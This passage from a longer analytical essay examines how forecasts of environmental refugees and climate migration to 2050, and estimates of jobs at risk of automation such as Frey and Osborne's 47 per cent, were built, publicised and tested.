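| Public works, mainly dams | 1 million | 50 million displaced in China and India alone |

The parts do add up to 25 million, though only with the Horn of Africa included. Without it they come to 21 million.

The problem is how Myers chose what share of each larger group to count. His 6 million for China is 5 per cent of the country's internal migrants. At 4 per cent the figure would have been 4.8 million, and at 8 per cent it would have been 9.6 million. The Prague paper gives no calculation for the share. It says these people left their farms because decades of population growth had made plots scarce, which is as much an economic cause as an environmental one.

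In much of Africa, Myers counted people as environmental refugees because of where they had lived. He included all 7 million who had moved to get relief food, because he considered hunger in those places mainly environmental. Yet later in the same paper he wrote that Africa's famines could not all be blamed on drought, and he listed war, unemployment and bad government among the other causes of displacement. Under his method, someone who fled both a militia and a failed harvest would still count as an environmental refugee.

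Black found the same fault across the field. Researchers' only evidence that drought had caused migration was usually that people had left places where droughts happen. One researcher classed 4.1 million people who moved to cities in north-east Brazil in the 1960s as environmental refugees, while admitting that poverty had also driven people out of areas without drought. Black argued that a convincing case would need to show more people leaving when or where conditions got worse. One study that tested this, in the Senegal River valley in Mali, found that long-term emigration fell during the drought of the mid-1980s because families could not afford the journey, while trips of under six months became more common.

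Myers called the estimate of 25 million cautious, noting that deserts threatened the land of 135 million people and that 550 million were chronically short of water, so many migrants might have gone uncounted. But these figures count people exposed to environmental problems, and El-Hinnawi had already described how such people can stay. Most residents of Bangladesh's coastal lowlands knew about the floods, and often about opportunities elsewhere, but stayed because of family, tradition and the hope of getting more land.

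Some critics misdescribed the method. The migration scholar Stephen Castles told the BBC programme More or Less that Myers had mapped the areas that rising seas would flood and assumed that everyone there would leave. Nothing in the six-part list depends on sea level. The criticism may be fairer when applied to the figure of 200 million. Hannah Smith of the Climate Outreach and Information Network, a British charity, told Carbon Brief that this figure counted people exposed to risk. Myers replied on More or Less that he had interviewed governments, agencies and scientists and had visited refugee camps. Those visits may well have improved his guesses, but nobody else can use them to reproduce the total.

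The predicted doubling had even less support. It implies growth of 4.7 per cent a year for 15 years. Myers argued in Prague that growing numbers of poor people would put more pressure on land that was already overloaded. His own estimate had risen by 150 per cent between 1993 and 1995. The earlier figure was a minimum, so the two do not strictly conflict, but a change in counting had raised the total proportionally more than the growth he expected over the next 15 years.

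### Did the forecast fail?

Of the three versions of the prediction, only the map's title was definite enough to be proved wrong. Myers's "could well double" can't be scored because it has no probability attached and is compatible with any outcome. The UNU's "as many as 50 million" is compatible with any number up to 50 million.

Atkins tried to test the map against census data. Several of the places marked as at risk had growing populations, and some were among the fastest-growing in the world. This is good evidence that whole regions did not empty, but it can't show that nobody was forced to leave. In a district of 1 million people where births exceed deaths by 25,000 a year, floods could drive out 15,000 people for good and, if nobody moved in, the population would still grow by 10,000. If those 15,000 moved to a town in the same district, the district's population would grow by the full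 25,000, just as it would have without the floods. The UNU's own statement had included the Yemeni capital, Sana'a, as a problem site because its groundwater was running out, and its population was doubling every six years.

Believers in mass displacement had made the opposite mistake with the same kind of data. Black describes an estimate of migration from Bangladesh to the Indian state of Assam based on the 1951 and 1991 censuses. Its author assumed that the population had kept growing at its 1951 rate and counted everyone above that projection as a migrant. A poor count in 1951 or a higher birth rate would have produced the same surplus. Population totals alone can't show whether people fled.

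Counts of people displaced by disasters look like a better test. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, a research body in Geneva, estimated that disasters displaced 17 million people in 2009 and 42 million in 2010. Smith told Carbon Brief that at least 36 million were displaced in 2008, over 20 million of them by climate-related disasters and the rest by events such as earthquakes.

These are yearly flows, and most of the people soon go home. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995 the number of displaced people fell from over 300,000 to below 50,000 within three months. Myers was counting a stock of people who had left more or less permanently, with little hope of return. If the flow is steady, the two are related by:

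stock = yearly flow × average time away in years

At the 2010 rate of 42 million displacements a year, an average absence of three months would mean that 10.5 million people were away at any one time (42 million × 0.25). For that number to reach 50 million, the average absence would have to be 1.2 years at the 2010 rate or 2.9 years at the 2009 rate. The yearly counts do not show how long people were away, and they leave out slow causes such as soil erosion, which Myers thought very important.

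Bogardi's figures from 2005 raise a similar difficulty. He told Reuters that environmental problems had already displaced about 20 million people, while Resilience reported his estimate that up to 10 million more were displaced each year. If the 20 million is comparable with the 25 million that Myers gave for 1995, the number had fallen in ten years. It would then have had to grow by 20 per cent a year to reach 50 million by 2010. But if 10 million more people were displaced each year and none returned, five years would add 50 million to the 20 million already displaced.

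The answer therefore depends on who counts as a refugee.

| Definition | Number | Compared with 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Given refugee status for environmental reasons alone under the UN's 1951 convention | 0 | Far below |
| Displaced by a sudden disaster during 2010 | 42 million | Somewhat below |
| Displaced by a sudden disaster in 2008, 2009 or 2010 | 95 million, counting some people twice | Far above |
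| Displaced by public works in China and India, on Myers's figure | 50 million | Equal |
| Driven out more or less permanently by environmental damage, as Myers meant | No count | Unknown |

The count under the convention is zero because the convention covers only people who flee persecution. El-Hinnawi's definition includes people resettled for dams, so it would cover all 50 million people displaced by public works. By that definition, the world had reached the predicted total before the UNU issued its statement.

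The prediction of 50 million climate refugees by 2010 is still best described as unsupported. Castles said there was no evidence that climate change had forced "anything like that number" to move, and the people who repeated the forecast did not produce any. The prediction has not been disproved either, because nobody has counted how many people climate change displaced.

### Why the number lasted

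The lack of a count also made the figure harder to replace. Brown (2007), in *Climate change and forced migration*, a background paper for the UN's Human Development Report, noted that no institution was responsible for collecting data on environmental migrants. Brown thought writers repeated the available estimates either for shock value or "for want of a better figure". The Red Cross and Red Crescent used the 25 million estimate in its *World Disasters Report* for 2001, six years after Myers published it.

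Each repetition also gave the number a more authoritative source. A journalist who would have hesitated to rely on one scientist's rough estimate could cite the Red Cross or the United Nations, and few readers would learn that both had taken the figure from elsewhere. Brown caught a similar error in the UNU's statement, which said that New Zealand had agreed to accept all 11,600 citizens of the Pacific state of Tuvalu if the sea swamped their islands. Reuters repeated the claim, but no such agreement existed.

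Campaigners found the number useful because it made environmental refugees seem to outnumber the refugees governments already recognised. Simms (2003, *Environmental Refugees*) made this comparison in the Guardian, using the estimate of 25 million environmental refugees. On Myers's own figures, the comparison had been false in 1995, when there were 27 million conventional refugees. UNHCR's total of refugees and others in its care then fell to 19.2 million by early 2005. Nobody had updated the 25 million estimate, so the comparison became true without any new evidence about the environment.

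Myers and the UNU were open about wanting official recognition for these people. Myers argued that recognition might create a constituency for them and so help raise money to fight the spread of deserts. A large round number with a date only five years away suited that purpose better than a statement that millions of people were moving for mixed reasons, mostly within their own countries.

### Attention and credibility

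Bogardi told Reuters, "We're ringing a kind of scientific and political alarm bell." The problem was real. Most people who flee a flood or a failed harvest have no claim to refugee status. *Migration and sustainable development* reports that weather disasters displaced an average of more than 25 million people a year within their own countries over the past decade. That figure is a yearly flow, so it does not vindicate Myers's estimate of 25 million, which was a total at one time, but it is enough to justify concern.

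Steiner defended the warnings as a precaution in a Guardian article, *Climate migration will not wait for scientific certainty on global warming* (2011). According to a summary by IISD (2011), a research institute, he said that UNEP had withdrawn the map because it oversimplified the message and because the media had wrongly presented the findings as UNEP's. He also asked when prudence demands action if the science remains uncertain. Prudence is a sound reason to prepare before anyone can give a precise number, but a poor reason to publish one, since the case for flood shelters or legal protection would have been as strong with an honest range.

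The alarm did not quickly lead to the recognition Bogardi wanted. Two years after the UNU's statement, Brown found considerable resistance to widening the definition of a refugee. Rich countries feared new obligations, UNHCR was already overstretched, and some people worried that a broader category would weaken protection for those fleeing persecution. The word "refugee" also suggested crowds crossing borders, although the UNU had said that most of the displaced stayed in their own countries.

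Opponents of climate policy made use of the missed date. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *UN Embarrassed as “Climate Refugees” Fail to Show* compared concern about global warming to a doomsday cult whose prophecy had failed. UNEP removed the map just as people began asking about it, which Carbon Brief thought had inflated the story. No one seems to have measured whether the public trusted climate scientists less as a result. But the failed forecast embarrassed people who had not made it, including migration researchers who, according to Smith, had long regarded such numbers as educated guesswork at best.

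Myers's larger forecast, of 200 million climate migrants by 2050, was not treated this way because its date was further off. By 2007 it had become the accepted figure, cited by the IPCC and by the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. Myers told Brown that the figure had required some "heroic extrapolations". Later researchers used computer models to project climate migration to 2050.

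## Projections of climate migration to 2050

Researchers who now project climate migration publish their methods, so readers can check their totals, which they could never do with Myers's 200 million. The best-known projections come from two World Bank reports. *Groundswell* (Kumari Rigaud, de Sherbinin et al., 2018) covered sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America. *Groundswell Part II* (Clement, Kumari Rigaud et al., 2021) added East Asia and the Pacific, North Africa, and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Both reports project only migration within countries, and their highest total for 2050 is 216 million people. CIESIN, the Columbia University research centre that helped build the model, reports more than 150,000 downloads of the first report and, as of 2026, more than 1,300 citations (*The World Bank's Groundswell Report Series*).

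### How Groundswell counts migrants

Groundswell estimated migration indirectly. It modelled where people would live with and without climate damage, and treated the difference as migration.

They used a gravity model, in which large and nearby populations attract the most people. The team divided each country into squares about 14 kilometres across and scored the attractiveness of each one:

v_i = A_i × l_i × Σ P_j^α × e^(−β d_ij)

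Here P_j is the population of square j and d_ij is its distance from square i, so a square scores highly if many people live in or near it. α and β set how strongly population attracts and how quickly the attraction fades with distance. l_i excludes land where people can't settle, such as protected areas, steep slopes and land that the sea is likely to flood. A_i raises or lowers the score according to local water supplies and harvests. The model takes national population totals as inputs and, for each decade up to 2050, divides a country's population growth among its squares in proportion to their scores.

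This formula uses population as a proxy for jobs and wages. Clement and colleagues explain that consistent past data on both are hard to find for much of the world, and that they would have had to project future jobs and wages too.

To estimate the effect of water and harvests, the team first fitted a version of the model that left out both factors to population changes in the 1990s and 2000s. They then tested whether unusual water supplies or harvests accounted for that version's errors. They could do this only in countries with good enough census data, and applied the results to the rest of each region. The Kyrgyz Republic represents all of Central Asia, for example, and Morocco all of North Africa.

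A made-up country with three squares shows how the count works.

| Square | Population in 2050 without climate change | Population in 2050 with climate change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 80,000 | −20,000 |
| B | 200,000 | 230,000 | +30,000 |
| C | 300,000 | 290,000 | −10,000 |

The team adds up the positive differences and gets 30,000 climate migrants for this country. This net figure leaves out anyone who moved and came back before 2050.

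Some of the people counted as migrants may never move. Suppose that 10,000 people would have left a farming district without climate change, and that better rainfall persuades 4,000 of them to stay. The map with climate change then shows 4,000 more people in the district than the map without it, and the method counts them as arrivals. Clement and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider such cases relatively rare. The team also adds up only the positive differences, so the total can't fall below zero and would rise if climate change kept people at home.

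The report models coasts more roughly. It uses IPCC projections in which the sea rises by about 22 centimetres by 2050 with low emissions and 25 centimetres with high emissions. The team added an allowance for storm surges, which brought the totals to 1 metre and 2 metres, and treated the affected land on every coast as uninhabitable. They chose these round figures partly for convenience, since smaller rises would barely have registered on such large grid squares. The allowance widened the gap between low and high emissions from less than 4 centimetres to 1 metre, which probably exaggerates how many coastal moves lower emissions would prevent by 2050.

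Clement and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because the model leaves out sudden disasters such as cyclones, except where they affect water supplies and harvests over several years. But the water and crop models hold technology fixed after 2005 and allow for no adaptation, which probably pushes the total up. Nobody has shown which omission has the larger effect, so the totals may not be a lower bound.

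### Three scenarios and a headline

The table gives the 2021 totals for all six regions, in millions of internal migrants by 2050.

| Scenario | Emissions | Development | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | High | Unequal | 124.6 | 170.3 | 216.1 |
| More inclusive development | High | Moderate | 90.9 | 125.2 | 159.7 |
| More climate-friendly | Low | Unequal | 44.2 | 78.4 | 112.6 |

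None of the scenarios has a probability. Climate researchers disagree about whether emissions as high as those in the first two are realistic, and some argue that such emissions do not fit the kinds of development the team paired them with. Even the highest projection, 216.1 million, is less than 3 per cent of the population projected for the six regions.

A World Bank policy note gives West Africa an average of 54.4 million migrants in the pessimistic scenario, nearly a third of the average for all six regions combined. The team estimated how West Africans respond to water shortages and poor harvests using data from just two countries, Guinea and Mauritania.

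The ranges are also narrower than they should be. Each average comes from four runs, which combine two climate models with two pairs of water and crop models. Clement and colleagues label the outer figures "minimum" and "maximum", but in every region they lie equally far from the average. They therefore appear to be the limits of the report's 95 per cent confidence interval:

average ± 1.96 × SD / √4

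SD is the standard deviation of the four runs. The formula measures how precisely the four runs determine their average, but it does not give a prediction interval for the number of migrants. Beyer, Schewe and Abel (2023), in *Modeling climate migration*, object that Groundswell's intervals reflect uncertainty in only one of several inputs. The intervals leave out uncertainty about the model's parameters and its fit to the data.

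In another respect, the pessimistic range may be too wide. The figure of 216.1 million is the sum of six regional upper limits, which makes sense only if the regions all turn out high together. If their errors were independent, the same regional figures would give a range of about 149 million to 192 million. The errors are probably somewhat dependent, because the projections for every region use the same two climate models.

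The highest figure nevertheless became the headline. In the overview of the 2018 report, Kumari Rigaud and colleagues gave ranges of 65 to 105 million and 31 to 72 million for the two milder scenarios, but gave only the upper figure, 143 million, for the pessimistic one. The regional results printed in 2021 imply a range of about 92 to 143 million for that scenario. The 2018 overview did warn readers to treat the results as "a plausible range of outcomes rather than precise forecasts".

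The World Bank's press release *Climate Change Could Force 216 Million People to Migrate Within Their Own Countries* (2021) gave neither a range nor an average. A graphic in the overview by Clement and colleagues put the number at "more than 216 million", which turned the upper limit into a minimum. Leahy had done the same to the UNU's figure of 50 million in 2005, whereas the World Bank changed its own figure.

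Journalists kept some of the context. CBS News' *Climate change could push over 200 million people to leave their homes* explained below the headline that the number came from the most pessimistic scenario. The Christian Science Monitor's *Severe climate could displace 200 million by 2050, report finds* gave the full range of 44 to 216 million in a photo caption.

The World Bank also announced that early action could reduce climate migration by as much as 80 per cent. That figure compares the lowest estimate in the climate-friendly scenario with the highest in the pessimistic one. Comparing the averages instead gives a reduction of 54 per cent, and lowers the announced reduction from more inclusive development from 60 per cent to 26 per cent. Much of the announced benefit therefore comes from using opposite ends of wide ranges.

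### Seven models for Africa

Other researchers have tried to answer similar questions with different methods. *The magnitude of climate change-induced migration* (Schewe and Beyer, 2025) compared seven models that project climate migration across a continent or the world. Jacob Schewe also co-wrote both Groundswell reports, so he was partly reviewing his own work. The table shows the paper's figures for Africa around 2050 with medium-high or high emissions, given as the total number of moves climate change would add, in millions.

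| Model | Type | International moves | Internal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy, with several climate hazards | Whole-system | +3 to +9 | −7 to +2 |
| Population gravity model, as in Groundswell | Whole-system | No figure | +50 to +110 |
| Simulated individuals responding to drought | Whole-system | More than +5 | More than +4 |
| Migration model in which warming acts only through national income | Whole-system | +0.02 to +0.4 | No figure |
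| Water supplies and harvests | Regression | +0.2 to +1.9 | No figure |
| Temperature and rainfall, worldwide data | Regression | +15 to +30 | No figure |
| Temperature and rainfall, sub-Saharan data, from 2012 | Regression | +30 to +280 | No figure |

The comparison is approximate because the drought model's figures are for the end of the century and cover only the 20 largest flows, and Schewe and Beyer had to derive some of the others from results for different areas or dates. But such adjustments can't explain gaps this large. After Schewe and Beyer dropped the highest and lowest projections of international migration, the rest still ran from 0.2 million to 30 million, a factor of 150. For internal migration, some models project that climate change will increase the number of moves, while others project that it will reduce it.

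Some of the disagreement arises because a model that includes only drought, or only the effect of warming on national income, will usually project less migration than one with several hazards. But the models differ in so many other ways that Schewe and Beyer could not trace the gaps to particular choices. They also found that the seven projections disagree more than the early estimates from the period of Myers's work, even though the newer methods are far more rigorous.

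The comparison also casts doubt on a common reason for studying internal migration. Clement and colleagues focused on it because most migrants stay within their own countries. Schewe and Beyer could compare internal and international climate migration in three models. Internal migration was higher in one, lower in another, and about the same in the third.

Similar models can produce conflicting projections. The gravity model's figures in the table come from the Africa Climate Mobility Initiative (ACMI), which used an approach similar to Groundswell's. According to Beyer, Schewe and Abel, the Groundswell model projected more climate migration in Africa with more warming, while ACMI's model projected less.

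### Checks against the past

Nobody can compare these projections with the outcome yet, because 2050 is more than two decades away. Until then, the main tests are whether different models give similar results and whether they reproduce past changes.

Schewe and Beyer found comparisons with past migration trends for only two of the seven models: the one in which warming acts through national income and the regression on water and harvests. Neither reproduced how migration had changed over time. The other five may be more or less accurate, but Schewe and Beyer found no tests of them against past trends.

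Groundswell tested its model's estimates of population, but not of migration. It withheld half the squares in Mexico and half in Ethiopia, fitted the model to the rest, and estimated the 2010 population of the withheld squares. Adding water and harvests to the model reduced the average error from 12.8 to 11.3 per cent in Mexico and from 17.3 to 15.4 per cent in Ethiopia.

These improvements are small and don't show that the model can project migration. As with Foresight's displacement totals, a small error in a square's population can hide a large error in the number who moved. The withheld squares also came from the same decade as the others, so success with them doesn't show that the relationships will hold in a later one.

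The model can be backtested more strictly by fitting it only to data up to 2010 and comparing its projections with censuses from around 2020. Even a perfect match would confirm only the projected population distribution with climate change. The number of climate migrants also depends on a projection without climate change, which no census can check, so it will still be an estimate in 2050.

### Why a sound estimate can give a poor projection

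Four of the seven models in Schewe and Beyer's comparison are whole-system models, which try to describe all migration and everything that affects it:

m = f(C, X)

Here m is the number of migrants, C is the climate, and X is everything else, such as incomes, population, wars and border rules. The other three are regressions that isolate the effect of weather. A researcher might compare emigration from a country in unusually hot years with emigration in ordinary years. To do this without explaining all of X, the researcher assumes that climate and other influences act separately:

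m = g(C) · h(X)

In practice g(C) is often C^α, where α is roughly the percentage change in migration when C rises by 1 per cent. Researchers replace h(X) with a constant for each country or a simple trend over time. This can work well over a short period because incomes and borders may change little, but by 2050 they may have changed a great deal.

Suppose 100,000 people leave a country in an ordinary year, half of them from farming families. A drought raises departures from farming families by 20 per cent, or 10,000 people, and doesn't change other departures. Total emigration rises by 10 per cent, so the researcher correctly estimates that g(C) is 1.10 in a drought.

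By 2050 drought has become normal. Even without drought, 200,000 people a year would leave, double the earlier number, because of population growth and contacts abroad. But only a fifth of them now come from farming families. The table compares two projections with two possible outcomes.

| Calculation | Extra migrants a year |
|---|---|
| Projection that holds everything else constant: 10% of 100,000 | 10,000 |
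| Projection that updates total emigration: 10% of 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Outcome if drought still raises farm departures by 20%: 20% of 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Outcome if drought has made farmers too poor to travel and cuts their departures by 20% | −8,000 |

Both projections are too high, even though the estimate of drought's past effect was exact. That effect depended on how many people farmed, but the formula assumes no such interaction. Updating total emigration made the projection worse because the researcher corrected one part of h(X) without noticing that g(C) had also changed.

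Migration also affects later migration, because it leaves fewer people behind but gives them more contacts abroad. Researchers can account for some of this by tracking who has moved. Interactions with income are harder to account for, because nobody knows how strong they are, and in standard scenarios the world economy grows three- to eightfold by 2100.

Estimates of past effects are often less certain than in the example. Beyer, Schewe and Abel list six common hypotheses, including that higher temperatures increase international migration and that low rainfall increases internal migration. For each, they cite studies that support it and others that found no significant effect or the opposite effect.

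Whole-system models can include interactions, but only if researchers know which ones matter and have enough data to measure them. Their projections of international migration range from 20,000 to 9 million extra moves, so modeling more of the system has not yet made projections more reliable.

### When climate change keeps people at home

People need money to move, and a failed harvest can take it away. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 families in a poor district can afford to leave, and 20 per cent of those 300, or 60 families, do so. After several bad harvests, only 150 can afford the journey, and 30 per cent of them, or 45 families, choose to go. Families in a richer district would have more savings to draw on after the same harvests.

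| District | Families leaving before | Families leaving after |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% of 300 = 60 | 30% of 150 = 45 |
| Richer | 20% of 900 = 180 | 30% of 800 = 240 |

In both districts, families have more reason to leave, but migration falls in the poor one and rises in the richer one. Beyer, Schewe and Abel expect a similar pattern among countries that depend on farming, with crop losses reducing migration from the poorest and increasing it from those with higher incomes. Long-term emigration fell during Mali's drought in the 1980s, which fits this pattern. Where few people farm, crop losses may make no measurable difference.

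Estimates of climate change's past effect on migration also disagree about whether it increased or reduced movement. One of the studies that Schewe and Beyer reviewed found that warming had prevented 20,000 to 40,000 international moves from African countries from 1990 to 2020 because it slowed economic growth. Another found that climate change had added about 5 million international moves and 170 million internal ones in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2000. These findings do not strictly conflict, since the first study considered only the effect through national income. The studies are too few and too different to establish whether climate change has increased or reduced migration overall.

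A projection of low migration may therefore be bad news. The first Groundswell report (Kumari Rigaud et al., 2018) warned that the most vulnerable people could be "trapped in increasingly unviable areas", but neither it nor the second report estimates how many. A government that used the reports' migration totals to plan only for new arrivals in cities would overlook the people who could not leave.

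### The modellers' defence and their proposals

In *New Climate Migration Modelling Puts a Human Face on Climate Impacts* (2021), Alex de Sherbinin, a lead author of the Groundswell reports, writes that the numbers and locations are "almost certain to be different" by 2050 from those projected. He argues that the work got policymakers talking about how to prepare, and that its maps help them find places that may gain or lose people. Models of individual households rarely cover areas as large as those maps do.

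Critics had accused the reports of stoking fear of climate refugees to build support for cutting emissions. De Sherbinin called the accusation misleading because the model covers only moves within developing countries. That description is fair, but readers who see only a headline about 200 million people leaving their homes won't know where those people will go.

The maps may well be more useful than the totals, since a city can plan for faster growth without knowing exactly how many people will come. They still need to be read with care, because the team marks a place as a "high certainty" hotspot when all three scenarios agree, and all three use the same model. If the model is wrong about how people respond to water shortages, the same error will appear in each scenario. Clement and colleagues report that more detailed World Bank studies of West Africa and the Lake Victoria basin supported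 the original findings, but those studies used an updated version of the same method.

Beyer, Schewe and Abel want researchers to judge models by how well they explain migration, especially its changes over time. Many studies report only whether temperature or rainfall has a statistically significant effect, but a significant variable can barely improve the model's fit. A good overall fit can also be misleading. A separate constant for each pair of countries accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in migration flows, because large flows tend to stay large, but it does not explain why a flow changes.

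They also recommend using data on floods, water shortages and harvests instead of temperature and rainfall, modelling rich and poor migrants separately, and collecting better data on moves within countries. They favour machine learning because it can represent effects that reverse as incomes rise. Machine learning models can overfit, however, and past data contain few examples of the more extreme conditions expected by 2050.

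Schewe and Beyer suggest a more modest near-term goal of estimating how much climate change has already altered migration. Regressions suit this task better than projection because researchers can apply them to the same years they used to estimate the effect. Researchers would still have to work out what migration would have been without climate change, which is difficult even for the past. Climate change has already widened the income gap between rich and poor countries, and income affects who can afford to move.

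## Estimates of how many jobs AI could replace

Writers have often treated counts of jobs that machines could do as forecasts of unemployment, much as they treated counts of people at climate risk as forecasts of migration. In the best-known count, *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the American figure at 9 per cent. Both figures derive from the same 70 yes-or-no judgements about what computers could do.

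### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. It had usable data on 702 occupations, covering about 138 million jobs.

At a workshop in Oxford, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of some of these occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They kept only the 70 labels they felt most sure of. Of those occupations, 37 were labelled 1, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland 2019), two Melbourne economists' detailed check of the study.

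To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings for abilities they expected computers to lack, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. It gives each occupation a score, f, based on its nine ratings and converts the score into a probability:

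P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, 0.85 gives 70 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent.

Finally, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7, and counted everyone who worked in it. That gave 47 per cent of employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 per cent fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The choice of 0.7 was arbitrary, and Coelli and Borland found that a threshold of 0.5 would have given 64 per cent and a threshold of 0.9 only 31 per cent.

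Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the rest, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, not that they were right, because the test checked the predictions only against the remaining labels, which were also opinions.

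Some of those opinions look doubtful. The group marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting a firm's results. The labelling question also assumed that the necessary data would be available, but gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing more manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, even though Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to automation.

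The classifier sometimes contradicted the labels. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that the experts thought computers could not replace restaurant servers, but the classifier put the probability at 94 per cent. Frey and Osborne later argued that a chain of waiterless restaurants that opened in 2016 had proved the classifier right. One chain shows that such restaurants are possible, but not that most waiters will lose their jobs.

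### What the 47 per cent claimed about timing

Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 per cent measures the share of jobs highly exposed to automation. They wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which, counted from 2013, means between 2023 and 2033. They also wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and did not count new jobs.

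Other passages in the same paper read more like a forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested treating the probability scale as a rough timeline, on which high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected two waves of automation with a plateau between them, because few occupations had middling probabilities. Coelli and Borland think the gap in the middle is more likely a by-product of the method, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. In any case, the probability that a machine could do a job does not show when a machine will do it. Readers who expected half of all jobs to disappear by the early 2030s misread the paper, though these passages partly encouraged that reading.

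### Why Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn found 9 per cent

Arntz and colleagues objected that employers automate tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The probability for retail salespeople was 92 per cent, but only 4 per cent of them worked without either.

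The team used Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead of making a new assessment of the technology, and matched them to American workers in an OECD survey that asks people what they do at work. They estimated how the probabilities varied with tasks and personal characteristics, and used this to predict a probability for each worker. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a predicted probability of 70 per cent or higher. The average share across 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, with 6 per cent in Korea and 12 per cent in Austria.

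Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that the model behind the 9 per cent estimate used workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks. It would therefore rate a taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from automation than one without, though a self-driving car would replace either. Osborne and Frey also doubted that tasks vary enough within an occupation to lower the estimate from 47 per cent to 9.

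Coelli and Borland rejected much of Frey and Osborne's method but agreed with them on this point. The OECD survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Suppose that half the workers in one group have jobs rated 0.95 and the other half have jobs rated 0.25. Frey and Osborne's method counts half the group as high risk. A model that cannot distinguish the two halves rates everyone at about 0.60 and counts nobody as high risk. The total falls even if everyone with the same job title does identical work, so part of the drop to 9 per cent probably comes from the survey's broad groups.

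A later OECD study, which left out the personal characteristics, put 14 per cent of jobs across its member countries at high risk. Another 32 per cent had an estimated probability of automation between 0.5 and 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would have raised the high-risk share to 46 per cent.

### Three totals for the same 400 workers

In a hypothetical town, four occupations employ 100 workers each. The occupation method classes bookkeepers and shop assistants as automatable and counts all 200 of them. A simplified task method counts a worker only if machines could do the tasks that fill at least 70 per cent of that worker's hours.

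| Occupation | Share of each worker's hours that machines could do | Counted by occupation | Counted by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 90% for 25 workers, 60% for 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Shop assistants | 80% for 5 workers, 50% for 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Claims managers | 75% for 10 workers, 30% for 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Care workers | 20% for all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 (50%) | 40 (10%) |

Adding up the hours gives a third estimate, that machines could do 43 per cent of all the work in the town. The technology and the workers are the same in all three calculations. Lowering the task threshold to 60 per cent would include the other 75 bookkeepers and raise the task-based estimate from 10 to 29 per cent.

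None of these totals is the number of jobs that would be lost. If an employer automated everything possible in bookkeeping, the remaining work would fill about 33 full-time jobs, so about 67 of the 100 bookkeepers would be surplus if demand for bookkeeping stayed the same. The task method counted 25 of the 100, and the occupation method counted all of them.

Employers can also redesign the work. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne's reappraisal ten years after their first paper, points out that electric street lighting replaced lamplighters, not robots that carried ladders. Counting the tasks a machine could do would have made the job look safe until electric lighting arrived. This is a good argument against treating 9 per cent as an upper limit, but it doesn't support 47 per cent or any other number.

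### What happened to the jobs rated most at risk

An exposure figure cannot be scored like a forecast, but the ratings behind it should at least help predict which occupations grow more slowly. Coelli and Borland tested this on 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated high risk and by 10.9 per cent in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

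The exact probabilities predicted job growth better than the high-risk label did. An increase in probability from 0 to 1 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth over the five years, a statistically significant difference. When Coelli and Borland controlled for an older classification of work as routine or non-routine and manual or mental, the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by only about 1 per cent, and economists already knew that computers were replacing that kind of work. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had rated high risk, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

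The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tested the organisation's ratings of automation risk in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 18 per cent in the lower-risk half of occupations and by 6 per cent in the higher-risk half. This is a clearer success for the ratings, but the figures are simple averages, and routine work may explain much of this gap too. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk rating but the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth.

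A longer comparison in IndustryWeek, covering 2013 to the end of 2021, found a correlation of 0.26 between Frey and Osborne's ratings and job losses, so the ratings accounted for about 7 per cent of the differences in job losses between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest ratings, grew by 16.4 per cent.

The ratings therefore helped somewhat to predict which jobs would grow slowly, but they added little to a simple measure of routine work. They did not help predict total employment. All three tests end before language models came into wide use and before the decade or two had passed, so they don't settle whether the high-risk jobs will eventually disappear.

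### How Frey and Osborne read their estimate later

In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They compared it with an estimate someone might have made in 1900, when over 40 per cent of American workers were in farming, a share that is now under 2 per cent. The comparison supports their view that 47 per cent is not an absurd figure for exposure, but farm work took generations to decline, and people found other jobs.

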